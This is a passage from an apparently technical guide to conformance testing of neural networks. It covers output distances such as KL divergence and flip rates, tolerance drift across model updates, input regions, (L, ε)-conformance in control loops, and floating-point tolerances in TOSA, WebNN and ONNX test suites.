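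The second version's total variation, 0.221, is far above its flip rate. This seems to conflict with Almeida Felicio's ratio because the two figures describe different outputs. Flips are changes in the choice among four answers, while total variation covers every token the model might produce after the prompt, so it also counts probability that moves among tokens that play no part in choosing an answer. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping tokens into answers can never increase total variation. A tester should therefore measure distance on the output people will use. For a multiple-choice system, that is the answer, so 0.221 may overstate the difference that matters.

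Top-1 agreement can also be perfect because a model gives every question the same answer. In the same experiments, two small models answered "true" to every question in a reading test, at every level of quantization. Neither had any flips, and both scored 62.2 percent, the share of statements that were true. Agreement on this test is very weak evidence of agreement on other questions.

None of these distances measures whether the changes are improvements. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, who are affiliated with ByteShape, a company that makes quantized models, tested 28 versions of one model and 41 of another (*Displacement Is Not Direction*, 2026). Across all versions, higher KL divergence went with lower benchmark scores, but they found no significant relationship among the versions closest to the original. KL divergence still tracked how many answers changed between right and wrong,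 but did not reliably predict how many of those changes were for the better.

A conformance test checks whether the candidate behaves like the reference, so it can use a distance between outputs that does not measure quality. But a small distance cannot replace a test of quality, and a tolerance on distance cannot distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one. In an extreme case reported by Almeida Felicio, two ways of pruning the same model produced the same KL divergence on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

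### Why the reference should stay fixed

Being within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose a developer publishes five updates to a model, and each update's outputs are within 0.1 of the previous version's. If all the changes go in the same direction, the fifth update's outputs can differ from the original's by as much as 0.5, even though every update passed its comparison. In general, n steps of size ε can add up to nε.

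Small differences can add up over successive updates and change decisions that looked safe. Suppose the original's top class leads by 0.9 and each update changes any logit by at most 0.1. Overturning that lead requires some logit to change by at least 0.45, which one update cannot do but five can, because their changes can add up to 0.5.

Total variation adds up in the same way, but KL divergence can grow faster. It rises roughly with the square of a small shift, so five equal updates in the same direction can produce about 25 times the divergence of one. If each update diverges from the previous version by 0.001, the fifth could diverge from the original by about 0.025.

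Exact top-1 equivalence is transitive. If models A and B predict the same class on every input, and so do B and C, then A and C do too. When each model in a chain matches the previous one on only a share of inputs, however, disagreements can accumulate. After five steps with 98 percent agreement each, the last model can disagree with the original on up to 10 percent of inputs.

δ-top-1 equivalence can fail after only two steps. Take δ = 0.9 and a picture that the original calls a cat with confidence 0.95. The first update also says cat, but with confidence 0.51, so it passes. When the developer compares the second update with the first, this picture falls below δ and no longer counts. The second update can say dog and still pass.

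Developers should keep a copy of the original reference and compare every release with it. Comparing each release with the previous one helps find which update introduced a change, but it doesn't show whether the release still matches the original. When developers change the behaviour on purpose, they need a new reference and new validation, because the old evidence no longer applies. Two candidates that each stay within 0.1 of a fixed reference can still differ from each other by 0.2, which matters if one must be able to take over from the other.

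### How to justify a tolerance

The best basis for a tolerance is what the application requires. The accuracy requirements for the helicopter weight estimator allowed a difference of about 0.003. In speculative decoding, which speeds up language models, a small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. When the large model samples its tokens, the probability of acceptance is exactly 1 − total variation, so engineers can calculate how much a given distance slows generation. Where software stores or compares exact answers, the flip rate on that task is the figure to limit.

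If the reference and the candidate have the same weights, an analysis of rounding can show how far their outputs may differ when both programs are correct. A tighter tolerance would reject correct programs. Almeida Felicio notes that logits in bfloat16 fall on a grid with steps of 0.0625 to 0.25. A tolerance of 0.01 on such logits is equivalent to requiring an exact match. Rounding error cannot justify a tolerance for a pruned or retrained model, because its weights differ from the reference's for other reasons.

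The distance calculation can also be wrong. KL divergence is never negative in theory, but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that PyTorch's standard function returned negative values for 30.2 and 12.3 percent of tokens when it compared two 8-bit models with their originals in 16-bit arithmetic. The function also understated the average divergence by 19.0 and 4.4 percent. With one common setting it returned exactly zero, which would pass any tolerance. Such errors are worst for candidates close to the reference, where tolerances are tightest.

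Testers can also base a tolerance on the noise floor, the spread among accepted versions of the reference. *Sirius-Tiamat* cites Blagojevich and Sunderland, whose floor includes changes caused by batches, restarts and different engines. But the spread depends on which versions the tester accepts, and one careless implementation can widen it and so loosen the tolerance for every implementation tested. The spread also reflects only the variation people have accepted so far, which may be too much for a new use.

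Helcig and colleagues base one of their tolerances on how much an unquantized model's benchmark scores vary from run to run when it samples its answers, which they put at about 1 percent. They call a quantized model "task-lossless" if its scores stay within that variation. Some of their models met this standard at 3.3 bits per weight. Their stricter standard, an expected acceptance rate of at least 0.99, required 5 to 6 bits. Run-to-run variation justifies a tolerance on scores but not on probabilities, because random sampling can change the unquantized model's scores even when its probabilities stay the same.

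The model's intended use therefore sets the largest acceptable tolerance, while numerical error and ordinary variation set the smallest practical one. The helicopter weight estimator had a wide gap between these limits, but sometimes there is none. If two accepted set-ups of a reference already disagree on 3 percent of inputs and the use allows only 1 percent, the developers have to make the reference more stable before they can usefully test a candidate against it.

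## Which inputs the claim covers, and how far apart inputs may be

Testers often define the inputs a claim covers by distance, for instance as all pictures within 0.1 of a stored one. Distance between inputs is also part of the definition of conformance when the reference and the candidate receive slightly different inputs, as they do in a control loop.

### Choosing the input region

The simplest region is a box, which gives each input a lowest and a highest value and contains every combination in between, as the region for φ9 does. A claim over a box doesn't cover inputs outside it, which can include situations that matter. In *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024) trained networks to land a rocket from starting speeds of 40 to 55, but compared the networks over speeds of 0 to 40, so the claim left out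 almost every starting speed used in training.

Boxes also contain combinations of inputs that never occur. The rocket's box, with heights from 0 to 60, includes a rocket at ground level still descending at 40, which has already crashed. If two controllers disagree there, the claim fails even though the disagreement has no consequences. The problem grows with the number of inputs. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses records of human activity in which 561 numbers summarise the readings of a phone's motion sensors. These numbers depend on one another, so most combinations in the box don't correspond to any movement a person could make.

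Limiting the claim to small balls around known data points, each containing every input within a chosen distance of its centre, keeps it close to real inputs. But the balls cover very little of the input space. Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures that Berthier and colleagues also use, has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each. Balls of radius 0.1 in L∞ around all of them fill at most one part in 10^543 of the box of possible pictures. Most of that box is random noise, so the volume exaggerates how many realistic pictures the balls miss. Still, a new photograph of a shirt will seldom match a stored one to within 0.1 at every pixel.

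Test generators need a way to reject unrealistic inputs, and distance from labelled data is a common choice. DeepConcolic, a testing tool that Berthier and colleagues describe, rejects a generated input if its distance from a known example exceeds a threshold. The tester can measure that distance with L∞ or with L0, which counts the input components that differ. Norms cannot express some requirements, so the tool also accepts separate filters for them.

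In DeepConcolic's robustness tests, the threshold keeps the new picture realistic and justifies the assumption that the correct label has stayed the same. A conformance test needs the threshold only to keep the picture realistic, because the reference supplies the expected output. Conformance testers can therefore allow larger changes, but they will still miss valid inputs that resemble no labelled example.

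Inputs expected in use are the most relevant region and the hardest to define. A tester can collect them from logs, but logs of summer driving contain no snow, and rare emergencies may not appear. An attacker can also choose inputs that no ordinary user would send. Because "expected" has no sharp boundary, a claim about these inputs usually covers a stated share of inputs from a distribution.

Testers can combine these regions. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* starts from recorded data but also covers the inputs between the data points. It reduces the data to a few representative samples, uses them to divide the whole state space into separate parts, and computes bounds for each part that keep the network near a trusted model. One of its examples is a racing car that should obey Newton's laws. For most candidates, it is sensible to make one claim about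 every input in a small box around each dangerous situation and another about a share of the inputs expected in use.

### Pixel distance and meaning

Pictures that look alike to a person can be far apart in pixel values, and pictures with different meanings can be close. Take a black-and-white drawing of the digit 1 on a 28 by 28 pixel grid, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide.

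| Change to the drawing | What it shows | L∞ | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the contrast, so that every pixel changes by 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 |
| Move the stroke one pixel sideways | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 6.3 |
| Add a bar of 12 pixels at the top | 7 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 3.5 |

The moved stroke and the 7 are equally far from the original under L∞, and the 7 is closer under the other three measures. Any ball around the original that includes the moved stroke therefore also includes the 7 under any of these measures.

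The 7 does no harm in a conformance test, but no radius gives a useful region. A small ball misses ordinary variation, such as a moved stroke, and a ball large enough to include it also contains a lot of static, on which nobody needs the two models to agree.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, found four different distance measures among the five testing tools they compared. They wrote that there was no conclusion on which was best. They also mention structural similarity, which compares patterns in two images. A more direct solution is to define the region by the changes themselves, such as every shift of up to two pixels and every change in brightness of up to 20 percent. The claim then covers only the changes the tester has listed.

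When inputs have different physical units, the same radius can allow a tiny change in one and a large change in another. ACAS Xu mixes feet with radians, so an L∞ ball of radius 1 around an encounter allows the intruder's distance to change by up to one foot and its heading by up to 57 degrees. Testers should rescale such inputs before choosing a radius and publish the scaling as part of the claim.

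### When the two models receive different inputs

In a control loop, a controller repeatedly reads the state of a machine, called the plant, and sends it a command that changes the state. Suppose a developer runs the reference controller and a candidate replacement in separate loops, with both plants starting in the same state. The two controllers receive the same input at the first step. If their commands differ slightly, the plants move to slightly different states, and the controllers receive different inputs from the second step on.

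ε-equivalence limits the difference between outputs only when both models have the same input. A small example shows how little this can mean in a loop. Let the plant add each command to its current state. The reference sends 0 for any state up to 1, and for higher states its command rises steeply, reaching 10 at 1.01 and staying there. The candidate always sends 0.01 more than the reference would, so on equal inputs the two never differ by more than 0.01. Start both loops at 1. The reference sends 0 and the state stays at 1, while the candidate sends 0.01 and the state moves to 1.01. At the second step the reference sends 0 again and the candidate sends 10.01.

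Habeeb and colleagues therefore define conformance for pairs of inputs. A reference f and a candidate g are **(L, ε)-conformant** on a region if, for all inputs x and y in it,

‖f(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ + ε.

They use the L1 norm throughout. When x and y are equal, the first term is zero and the outputs may differ by at most ε. The definition therefore includes ordinary ε-equivalence, except that it also allows a difference of exactly ε.

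The reference in the example caused trouble because it was steep, and the **Lipschitz constant** measures steepness. A function f has Lipschitz constant K on a region if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all x and y in it. The neuron ReLU(1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂) has K = 1.9 if the tester measures input distance in L1, and K = 3.8 in L∞. For a whole ReLU network, multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance gives a valid constant, but usually one much larger than necessary. Five layers that can each triple a distance give 243, though they would rarely all triple the same difference. Testing cannot establish that a constant is valid, because the ratio of output distance to input distance for each tested pair gives only a lower bound on K.

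If the reference has Lipschitz constant K and the candidate is ε-equivalent to it, the two are (K, ε)-conformant. The proof compares both outputs with f(y), the reference's output on the candidate's input:

1. ‖f(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ + ‖f(y) − g(y)‖, by the triangle inequality.
2. The Lipschitz constant limits the first term on the right to K‖x − y‖.
3. ε-equivalence limits the other term to ε.

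For the neuron and its rounded copy, ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), the outputs differ by at most 0.4 when both inputs lie between −2 and 2, so the pair is (1.9, 0.4)-conformant on this range. This method does not use the candidate's Lipschitz constant. It is useful when a developer plans many updates, because they calculate the reference's constant once and then run only an ordinary ε-equivalence check on each new candidate.

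### A function that fails against its own copy

If L is too small, the definition can reject a perfect copy. Suppose the reference and the candidate are both f(x) = 5x, with L = 1 and ε = 0.1. On the inputs 0 and 0.1, the outputs are 0 and 0.5. The definition allows a difference of only 1 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so f does not conform to itself. The same happens with any two inputs more than 0.025 apart.

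No other candidate would do much better. If f and g are (L, ε)-conformant, then f(x) is within L‖x − y‖ + ε of g(y), and g(y) is within ε of f(y). The reference's output can therefore change by at most L‖x − y‖ + 2ε between inputs x and y. The reference f(x) = 5x exceeds this bound on any region wider than 0.05, so no candidate can conform to it there.

Raising L to 5 solves the problem. Raising ε instead is worse because it can let a wrong candidate pass. On inputs from 0 to 1 with L = 1, the copy passes only when ε is at least 4. But the candidate x + 4 then passes too, although it returns 4 at input 0, where the reference returns 0.

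A failed (L, ε) check can mean that the models disagree or that the reference is steeper than L allows. Before testing a candidate, the tester should run the same check on the reference against itself. If it fails, L is too small. A steep reference still matters in a control loop, since it can turn a small difference in state into a large difference in commands, but it is not evidence against the candidate.

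### How far two loops can drift apart

For a linear plant, (L, ε)-conformance gives a limit on how far the two loops can separate. The plant's next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the current state, u is the command, and A and B are fixed matrices. Write ‖A‖ for the most that A can stretch a vector, and likewise ‖B‖. Suppose the states differ by at most Δ at some step. The commands then differ by at most LΔ + ε, and the next states differ by at most

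‖A‖Δ + ‖B‖(LΔ + ε) = hΔ + ‖B‖ε, where h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L.

Both loops start in the same state, so Δ begins at zero. Applying the formula k times gives the theorem of Habeeb and colleagues: after k steps the states differ by at most

‖B‖ε(hᵏ − 1)/(h − 1),

or k‖B‖ε if h is exactly 1. If the loops start a distance d apart, the same argument adds hᵏd to the limit.

In the rocket model, the state consists of height and downward speed. Each step lasts 0.001 time units, and each unit of thrust lowers the speed by 0.1, so ‖B‖ = 0.1. Habeeb and colleagues set L = 1 and ε = 2. At the first step, the thrusts differ by at most 2, so the resulting speeds differ by at most 0.2. At the second step, this difference in state increases the difference in thrust by at most 0.2.

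They used two versions of the plant. In the undamped version, ‖A‖ is 1.001 and h is 1.101. The damped version multiplies height and speed by 0.8 at every step, which gives ‖A‖ = 0.801 and h = 0.901. This damping is physically unrealistic, but they added it to study a case with h below 1. Their published limits after 10 steps are 3.20 for the undamped version and 1.3079 for the damped one. The formula gives the other values.

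| Steps | Limit, undamped | Limit, damped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 1.31 |
| 20 | 11.6 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 241 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 29,900 | 2.02 |

The undamped limit grows by about 10 percent a step. After 100 steps it is almost 500 times the rocket's starting height of 60, which is too large to be useful. A rocket falling from 60 at a steady speed of 40 takes 1,500 steps to reach the ground, and by then the limit is about 10^63. The damped limit levels off at 0.2/0.099, or about 2.02, because each step shrinks old differences by more than the controllers can add to them.

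The practical aim is to transfer a safety proof from one version of a controller to the next, a use of conformance that Habeeb describes in *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems*. If the old controller keeps the plant at least 2.1 away from every unsafe state, the new controller is safe too, because the damped limit never reaches 2.1. The undamped limit is 1.90 after seven steps and 2.30 after eight, so it guarantees safety for only seven steps.

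The argument requires both loops to stay inside the region that the check covered, because the formula uses conformance at every state they visit. But the definition is stricter than the argument needs. It covers all pairs of inputs, including opposite corners of the box, while the damped loops are never more than 2.02 apart, so a claim about pairs up to that distance would be enough.

### What the rocket experiments found

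Habeeb and colleagues trained five networks with two to six hidden layers and compared every pair. They merged each pair into one network so that nnenum, an existing verification tool, could check all pairs of inputs in the box at once. The networks were separate designs that learned the same task, so they may differ more than successive versions of one controller would.

On a laptop-class processor, the tool usually rejected non-conforming pairs within seconds, because it had to find only one counterexample. Confirming conformance took longer, because the tool had to rule out every violation. Changing L and ε barely affected that time, but larger networks took longer. The team also checked eight pairs of small collision-avoidance networks, with three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and every check finished within a second.

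They then ran the rocket loops from a height of 60 and a speed of 40 and measured how far the states separated. The deviation was always below the limit, as the theorem guarantees, and the gap was considerable, especially in the undamped version. A single starting state cannot show how close the worst case comes to the limit, but Habeeb and colleagues regard the gap as an obstacle to transferring proofs and want tighter bounds.

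A tester can often choose among several pairs of L and ε that a candidate satisfies. In a test on a tiny network and a copy with every weight shifted by 0.0001, the smallest L gave the tightest limit. This need not hold for short runs. After one step the limit is ‖B‖ε for any L, so the smallest ε gives the tightest limit. In a second test with larger shifts, the ε needed at L = 1 rose steeply with the size of the shift.

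Another approach compares the whole control loop with a trusted one instead of comparing the controllers. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) aims to keep a neural-controlled loop's output near that of a reference loop when the input varies within limits. In the later *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems*, Zenati (2026) notes that related methods typically prove that a system stays within bounds but do not show how far it can depart from a reference loop in the worst case.

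### Allowing for differences in timing

Engineers faced a related problem before neural controllers became common. An implementation of a control system may produce the right output slightly early or late. Suppose a reference model opens a valve at 2.00 seconds and the implementation opens it at 2.05 seconds. For those 0.05 seconds, one output is 0 and the other is 1. A test that allows the outputs to differ by at most 0.1 at each instant rejects the implementation, although the delay may be harmless.

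*Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) allows outputs to differ in both time and value. (A cyber-physical system is one in which software interacts with physical equipment.) Two output records are **(τ, ε)-close** if every sample in either record has a partner in the other less than τ away in time and less than ε away in value. If the system switches between modes, such as gears, and the tester can observe the switches, both samples must also come after the same number of switches. Two systems conform if their outputs are (τ, ε)-close for every starting condition and input signal over a stated test period. With τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the late valve passes.

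The main example is a fuel controller for a car engine. The implementation contains look-up tables, which the model replaces with polynomials. The polynomials give slightly different values and usually take longer to compute than a table look-up, so the designer expects differences in both value and timing. Clock drift and cheap components have similar effects.

There may be no single smallest pair of tolerances. Suppose an output rises by 2 units a second and the implementation is 0.1 seconds late. A tester can describe this as a time difference of 0.1 seconds, a value difference of 0.2 units, or a mixture such as 0.05 seconds and 0.1 units. Abbas and colleagues fix one tolerance and search for the smallest value of the other, which shows the designer how much smaller the value tolerance could be if the timing tolerance were larger.

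For a smooth signal, a timing tolerance converts into a value tolerance by the same argument as for the Lipschitz constant. If the reference's output changes by at most r per second, any (τ, ε)-close candidate is within ε + rτ of it at every instant. No such r exists at a sudden switch, so engineers need a separate tolerance for timing.

The definition can accept differences that a user would notice. If a reference output flickers between 0 and 1 several times within τ, a candidate that flickers ten times as fast also passes, unless the tester counts the switches. A tester who records outputs every 0.1 seconds can also miss the valve's 0.05-second delay, because it can fall entirely between two samples. *Sound Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Araujo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) shows that a sound verdict depends on the sampling rate and on how the system behaves over time,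 and proves error bounds that take both into account.

A property of the reference carries over to a (τ, ε)-close implementation in a weaker form. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) gives rules for rewriting a requirement that the reference meets into one that the implementation must meet. For example, if the reference always reaches 80 degrees within 5 seconds, then with τ = 0.1 and ε = 2 the implementation must exceed 78 degrees within 5.1 seconds.

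(τ, ε)-closeness compares the complete systems under the same external inputs, so it includes the effects of feedback but gives no formula for predicting them from the controllers alone. (L, ε)-conformance gives such a formula, but assumes that each controller produces its output instantly. A network on a slower chip may compute the correct thrust but deliver it 0.01 time units late. The controllers are still identical under (L, ε)-conformance, but a rocket descending at a speed of 40 falls another 0.4 before the thrust changes.

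## The same weights on different software and hardware

Identical weights can produce different outputs on different software or hardware because almost every addition and multiplication rounds its result, and two correct programs can round at different points. A tester has to decide how large a difference rounding can cause, because anything larger suggests a fault.

### Where the differences come from

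A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant bits. The 16-bit format float16 keeps 11 significant bits. It can store every whole number up to 2048, but only the even ones between 2048 and 4096. Adding 1 to 2048 gives 2049, which is halfway between the storable numbers 2048 and 2050. The usual rule is to round a tie to the neighbour whose last significant bit is zero, so the result is 2048. As a result, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050.

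Most of a neural network's computation is adding up long lists of products, and different programs add them in different orders. One program may go through the list from start to finish, while another adds neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those sums. A graphics processor (GPU) usually cuts the list into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and combines the results. All of these methods are correct, but each can give a different answer in floating point.

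Fusing operations also changes the result. A fused multiply-add computes ab + c with one rounding instead of two. For example, suppose a = b = 1.0078125 and c = −1.015625 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits. The exact product ab is about 1.015686, which rounds to 1.015625, so separate steps give 0. The fused instruction gives about 0.000061. Compilers also fuse whole operators. A program that adds numbers to a matrix product before storing it can skip a rounding to 16 bits that a separate addition would need.

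Chips also differ in their arithmetic. *Operator Tolerance Conformance Considerations* (Robinson, 2022) lists devices that take 32-bit numbers but compute with only 10 of the 23 stored fraction bits. Some devices replace very small numbers with zero. When a result is too large for the format, some return infinity and others return the largest number they can store. Drivers may also look up values of functions such as the exponential in a table instead of calculating them.

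Even on one machine, the batch size can change the result. A server processes several users' requests together, and the fastest way to divide the work depends on how many there are. A GPU may split each long sum among many processing units to keep them busy when there is only one request, but it can give each unit whole sums when there are 100. This changes the order of the additions, so a user who sends the same text twice can get different numbers depending on how many requests other people sent at the same time.

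### How large the error can get

The standard worst-case bound on the rounding error in a sum of n products uses the rounding unit u, the largest relative error of a single operation.

1. Each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ lies between −u and u.
2. Each product goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, so rounding affects it at most n times.
3. If nu is less than 1, these n factors together change the product by at most a share nu/(1 − nu).
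4. The error in the sum is therefore at most nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of the products' absolute values.

| Format | Significant bits | Rounding unit u | Worst-case factor for n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 32-bit | 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00006 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.00049 | 1 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0039 | No bound, because nu = 4 |

If all the products have the same sign, the factor limits the relative error of the sum. When positive and negative products nearly cancel, the relative error can be much larger. For example, if the absolute values add up to 1,000 but the total is only 0.1, the bound in 32-bit arithmetic allows an error of 0.06, more than half the total.

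The missing bound for bfloat16 reflects a real risk of large errors. If a program adds 1,024 ones to a running total in bfloat16, the total stops at 256, which is 75 percent too low, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256.

For this reason, processors usually multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits. The product of two bfloat16 numbers fits into 32 bits exactly, so only the additions cause rounding, and their combined error is at most about 0.00006 times the sum of the products' absolute values. Rounding the total back to bfloat16 adds an error of at most 0.0039 times the result. This final rounding causes most of the error unless the products largely cancel each other.

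Actual errors tend to be much smaller than the worst case, since some roundings go up and others go down. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) derives worst-case and probabilistic bounds for fused multiply-adds and for the matrix units known as tensor cores. The probabilistic bounds grow with the square root of n, so for 1,024 products they are roughly 32 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. But they depend on the errors behaving randomly. For the sum of 1,024 ones, √n × u is about 0.13, far below the actual error of 0.75, because every rounding after the sum reaches 256 is in the same direction.

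### Tolerance formulas

Let r be the reference's value and c the candidate's. Testers use four main rules:

- **Absolute tolerance:** |c − r| ≤ a.
- **Relative tolerance:** |c − r| ≤ b|r|.
- **Combined tolerance:** |c − r| ≤ a + b|r|.
- **Units in the last place (ULP):** c and r are at most k steps apart, where a step leads from one number in the format to the next.

A fixed absolute tolerance suits only values of a known size, since an error of 0.01 is negligible in a value of 1,000 but large in a value of 0.02. A relative tolerance adapts to the size of the value but becomes too strict near zero. When the expected value is exactly 0, as with the logarithm of 1, it allows no error at all. The combined rule still allows a small error there because it includes an absolute tolerance.

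An ULP grows with the magnitude of the number and depends on the format. Near 1,000, one ULP is 0.00006 in 32-bit arithmetic, 0.5 in float16 and 4 in bfloat16. ULPs also fail as a measure of error near zero, because floating-point numbers are very dense there. More than 800 million 32-bit numbers lie between 0 and 0.00000001.

Robinson recommends choosing the rule to suit the operator and argues that only absolute and ULP tolerances are needed, since a ULP count can replace a relative tolerance. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a relative tolerance of 0.001 equals about 8,400 to 16,800 ULP, depending on the value.

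### Inside TOSA's conformance suite

The Tensor Operator Set Architecture (TOSA) is a list of exactly defined operators that the chip designer Arm expects neural processors to implement. Arm's *TOSA Reference Model* supplies a trusted implementation and a conformance suite for testing chips and programs.

1. A generator creates tests, most of them for a single operator. It tries every combination of settings where that is practical and picks random ones elsewhere. The same random seed always produces the same tests.
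2. Some tests are deliberately invalid. The candidate must reject these with an error.
3. For valid tests, the reference model computes the expected output.
4. The candidate runs the same test and saves its output.
5. A checker compares the two outputs using the accuracy rule for that operator.

Arm's *TOSA 1.0.2 specification* requires integer operations to match exactly. It allows floating-point results to differ from a reference value computed in 64-bit arithmetic, which has negligible rounding error compared with a 16-bit or 32-bit candidate. For many operators, the result must be within a set number of ULPs of the reference value, where one ULP is the spacing between adjacent numbers in the candidate's format near that value.

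Sums of products need a more elaborate rule. The checker runs the operator a second time in 64-bit arithmetic with the absolute value of every input and weight. Call this result S. It then expresses each error in units of uS, where u is the rounding unit of the output format. For 1,000 sums of 1,024 products each, with 32-bit arithmetic throughout and no added constant, the rules work out as follows:

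| What the checker limits | Largest value allowed, in units of uS |
|---|---|
| Error of any single output | 2,048 |
| Root mean square of the errors | 40 |
| Average error, with its sign | 4 |

The limit of 2,048 is twice the worst-case bound, because TOSA allows for other ways of rounding. The limit on the root mean square is about 50 times stricter and grows with the square root of the sum's length, so it relies on most errors cancelling. The limit on the average, which applies only to some of the test data, catches a program whose errors are small but are all in the same direction. For instance, a constant error of 10 units would pass the other two checks and fail this one.

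Arm's *Appendix A* (2023), an earlier draft of the rules for test data, requires at least 1,000 sums per test for the statistics to be meaningful. One set of inputs checks that products with zero give exactly zero. Another starts with a product of 1, followed by much smaller products, to test for the problem that makes a bfloat16 total stop growing at 256. If the candidate adds in a different order, the tester must rearrange the data so that the largest product still comes first.

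For bfloat16 outputs with 32-bit totals, the limit on a single error falls to 8 units when n is 1,024. A program that keeps its total in bfloat16 and adds up 1,024 ones has an error of 192 units, so it fails. But a program that skips one of 1,024 equally large products passes, because its error is only a quarter of a unit. In a sum of nine products, the same mistake gives an error of 28 units, and the limit is 2. An operator therefore needs tests at several sizes, because short sums can reveal faults whose errors fall within the limit in long sums.

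A candidate can pass every TOSA test and still not comply, because the TOSA specification defines compliance by its written rules and calls its tests "not exhaustive". For operators with a local_bound setting, the default calculation of S also replaces every input with the largest input in the whole array, which loosens the limit wherever the inputs vary in size.

Arm has loosened its limits over time. In September 2024, Arm (2024) described an existing requirement as "too tight for BF16" and added a minimum allowance of 20 ULP. By 16 May 2025, when Arm (2025) marked version 1.0 as ready, it had also increased the allowances for sums of products and for the logarithm, sine, exponential and several other operators, according to its release notes. In version 1.0.2, Arm still warns that the precision requirements may change as people test more implementations.

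This is a sensible way to avoid rejecting sound chips, but it means the tolerance partly reflects what existing chips can do. It also means a claim of TOSA conformance should name the version.

### How WebNN, DirectML and ONNX set tolerances

WebNN is an interface that lets web pages run neural networks on whatever hardware a device has. Microsoft's DirectML does a similar job for Windows programs. Testing them raised the same problem as testing TOSA. Chaoweeraprasit's *Conformance Testing of Machine Learning API* recommends comparing results in ULPs with an "ideal" baseline that doesn't depend on any one device.

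Robinson's method starts from the number of input elements that contribute to each output element, which indicates how complex an operator is. For a matrix multiplication, this is the length of each sum. For a convolution with a 3 by 3 filter and 64 input channels, it is 3 × 3 × 64 = 576. Robinson then sets the tolerance by counting the operations that can lose precision and allowing about one ULP for each. The convolution has 576 multiplications and 575 additions, so its tolerance is 1,151 ULP. Softmax over 1,000 elements gets 3,003 ULP, and a simple linear activation gets 2.

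Robinson says this method works in practice and "beats pulling numbers out of thin air", but is not a rigorous proof. In his experiments, long sums and products stayed within about a third of the allowance, even with every rounding forced in one direction. But when positive and negative products nearly cancel, one ULP of the small result is tiny, and a correct program's error can exceed the limit. Robinson therefore suggests test inputs with the same sign, or whole numbers and powers of two. TOSA can use mixed signs because it measures errors against S, which does not shrink when products cancel.

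A tolerance based on an operation count also can't simply carry over to a shorter format. In float16, only 1,024 steps separate a number from twice its value, so a tolerance of 1,151 ULP would accept an answer more than twice the correct one. If the device keeps its totals in 32 bits, a much smaller tolerance is enough.

rustnn's *WebNN Implementation Status & Testing Strategy* (2025), from an independent implementation of WebNN, lists these tolerances for some common operators:

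| Operator | 32-bit | float16 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 ULP | 0 ULP |
| Sigmoid | 34 ULP | 3 ULP |
| Tanh | 44 ULP | 4 ULP |

ReLU needs no tolerance because it only keeps a number or replaces it with zero. Sigmoid's tolerance is 34 ULP in float32 and 3 ULP in float16. For outputs between 0.5 and 1, these are about 0.000002 and 0.0015, so the float16 tolerance is looser despite its smaller ULP count. For operators that sum an array, the tolerance varies with the array's size.

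The same status page reports a 100 percent pass rate for "active backends", based on 1,350 tests. That rate excludes 129 tests that rustnn skips because of known limitations, and all 1,479 tests on Apple's Core ML, which rustnn had switched off because the program crashed. A conformance report should give these test counts next to the pass rate.

The ONNX project takes a simpler approach. Its backend tests store an input and an expected output for each case, and by default they accept a relative error of 0.001 plus an absolute error of 0.0000001. For a 32-bit sum of 1,024 positive products, the three approaches compare like this:

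| Approach | Largest relative error accepted | Grows with the length of the sum? |
|---|---|---|
| TOSA | 0.00012 | Yes |
| Robinson's operation count | 0.00012 to 0.00024 | Yes |
| ONNX default | 0.001 | No |

ONNX's default tolerance is easy to apply and catches gross mistakes, such as a wrong padding rule. But it would accept a 32-bit sigmoid that is wrong by thousands of ULPs, which the WebNN tolerance rejects. It can also be too strict when a long sum nearly cancels. If the result is 0.0001, the default allows an error of only 0.0000002, which ordinary 32-bit rounding can exceed.

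### Why a network can fail when its operators pass

These suites mostly test operators one at a time, but a network chains hundreds of them, and later layers can enlarge an early error. Each layer can multiply the error by at most its Lipschitz constant. If 20 layers can each double it, an error of 0.000001 can grow to about 1, even if every operator passes its tests.

TOSA sets no separate limit on how far a whole network's output may be from the reference. A sequence of operators complies if its result could have come from compliant operators run one after another, with the same or higher precision in between. This rule lets chip makers fuse operators. Robinson also accepts fusion as long as the fused version has no more error than the separate steps.

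Even when every operator is within its tolerance, small differences can change the ranking of two classes with almost equal scores. A network can also contain mistakes that no operator test would find, such as a wrong weight or two layers connected in the wrong order. Chaoweeraprasit therefore recommends testing whole models as well as single operators, and comparing the models' top-ranked results.

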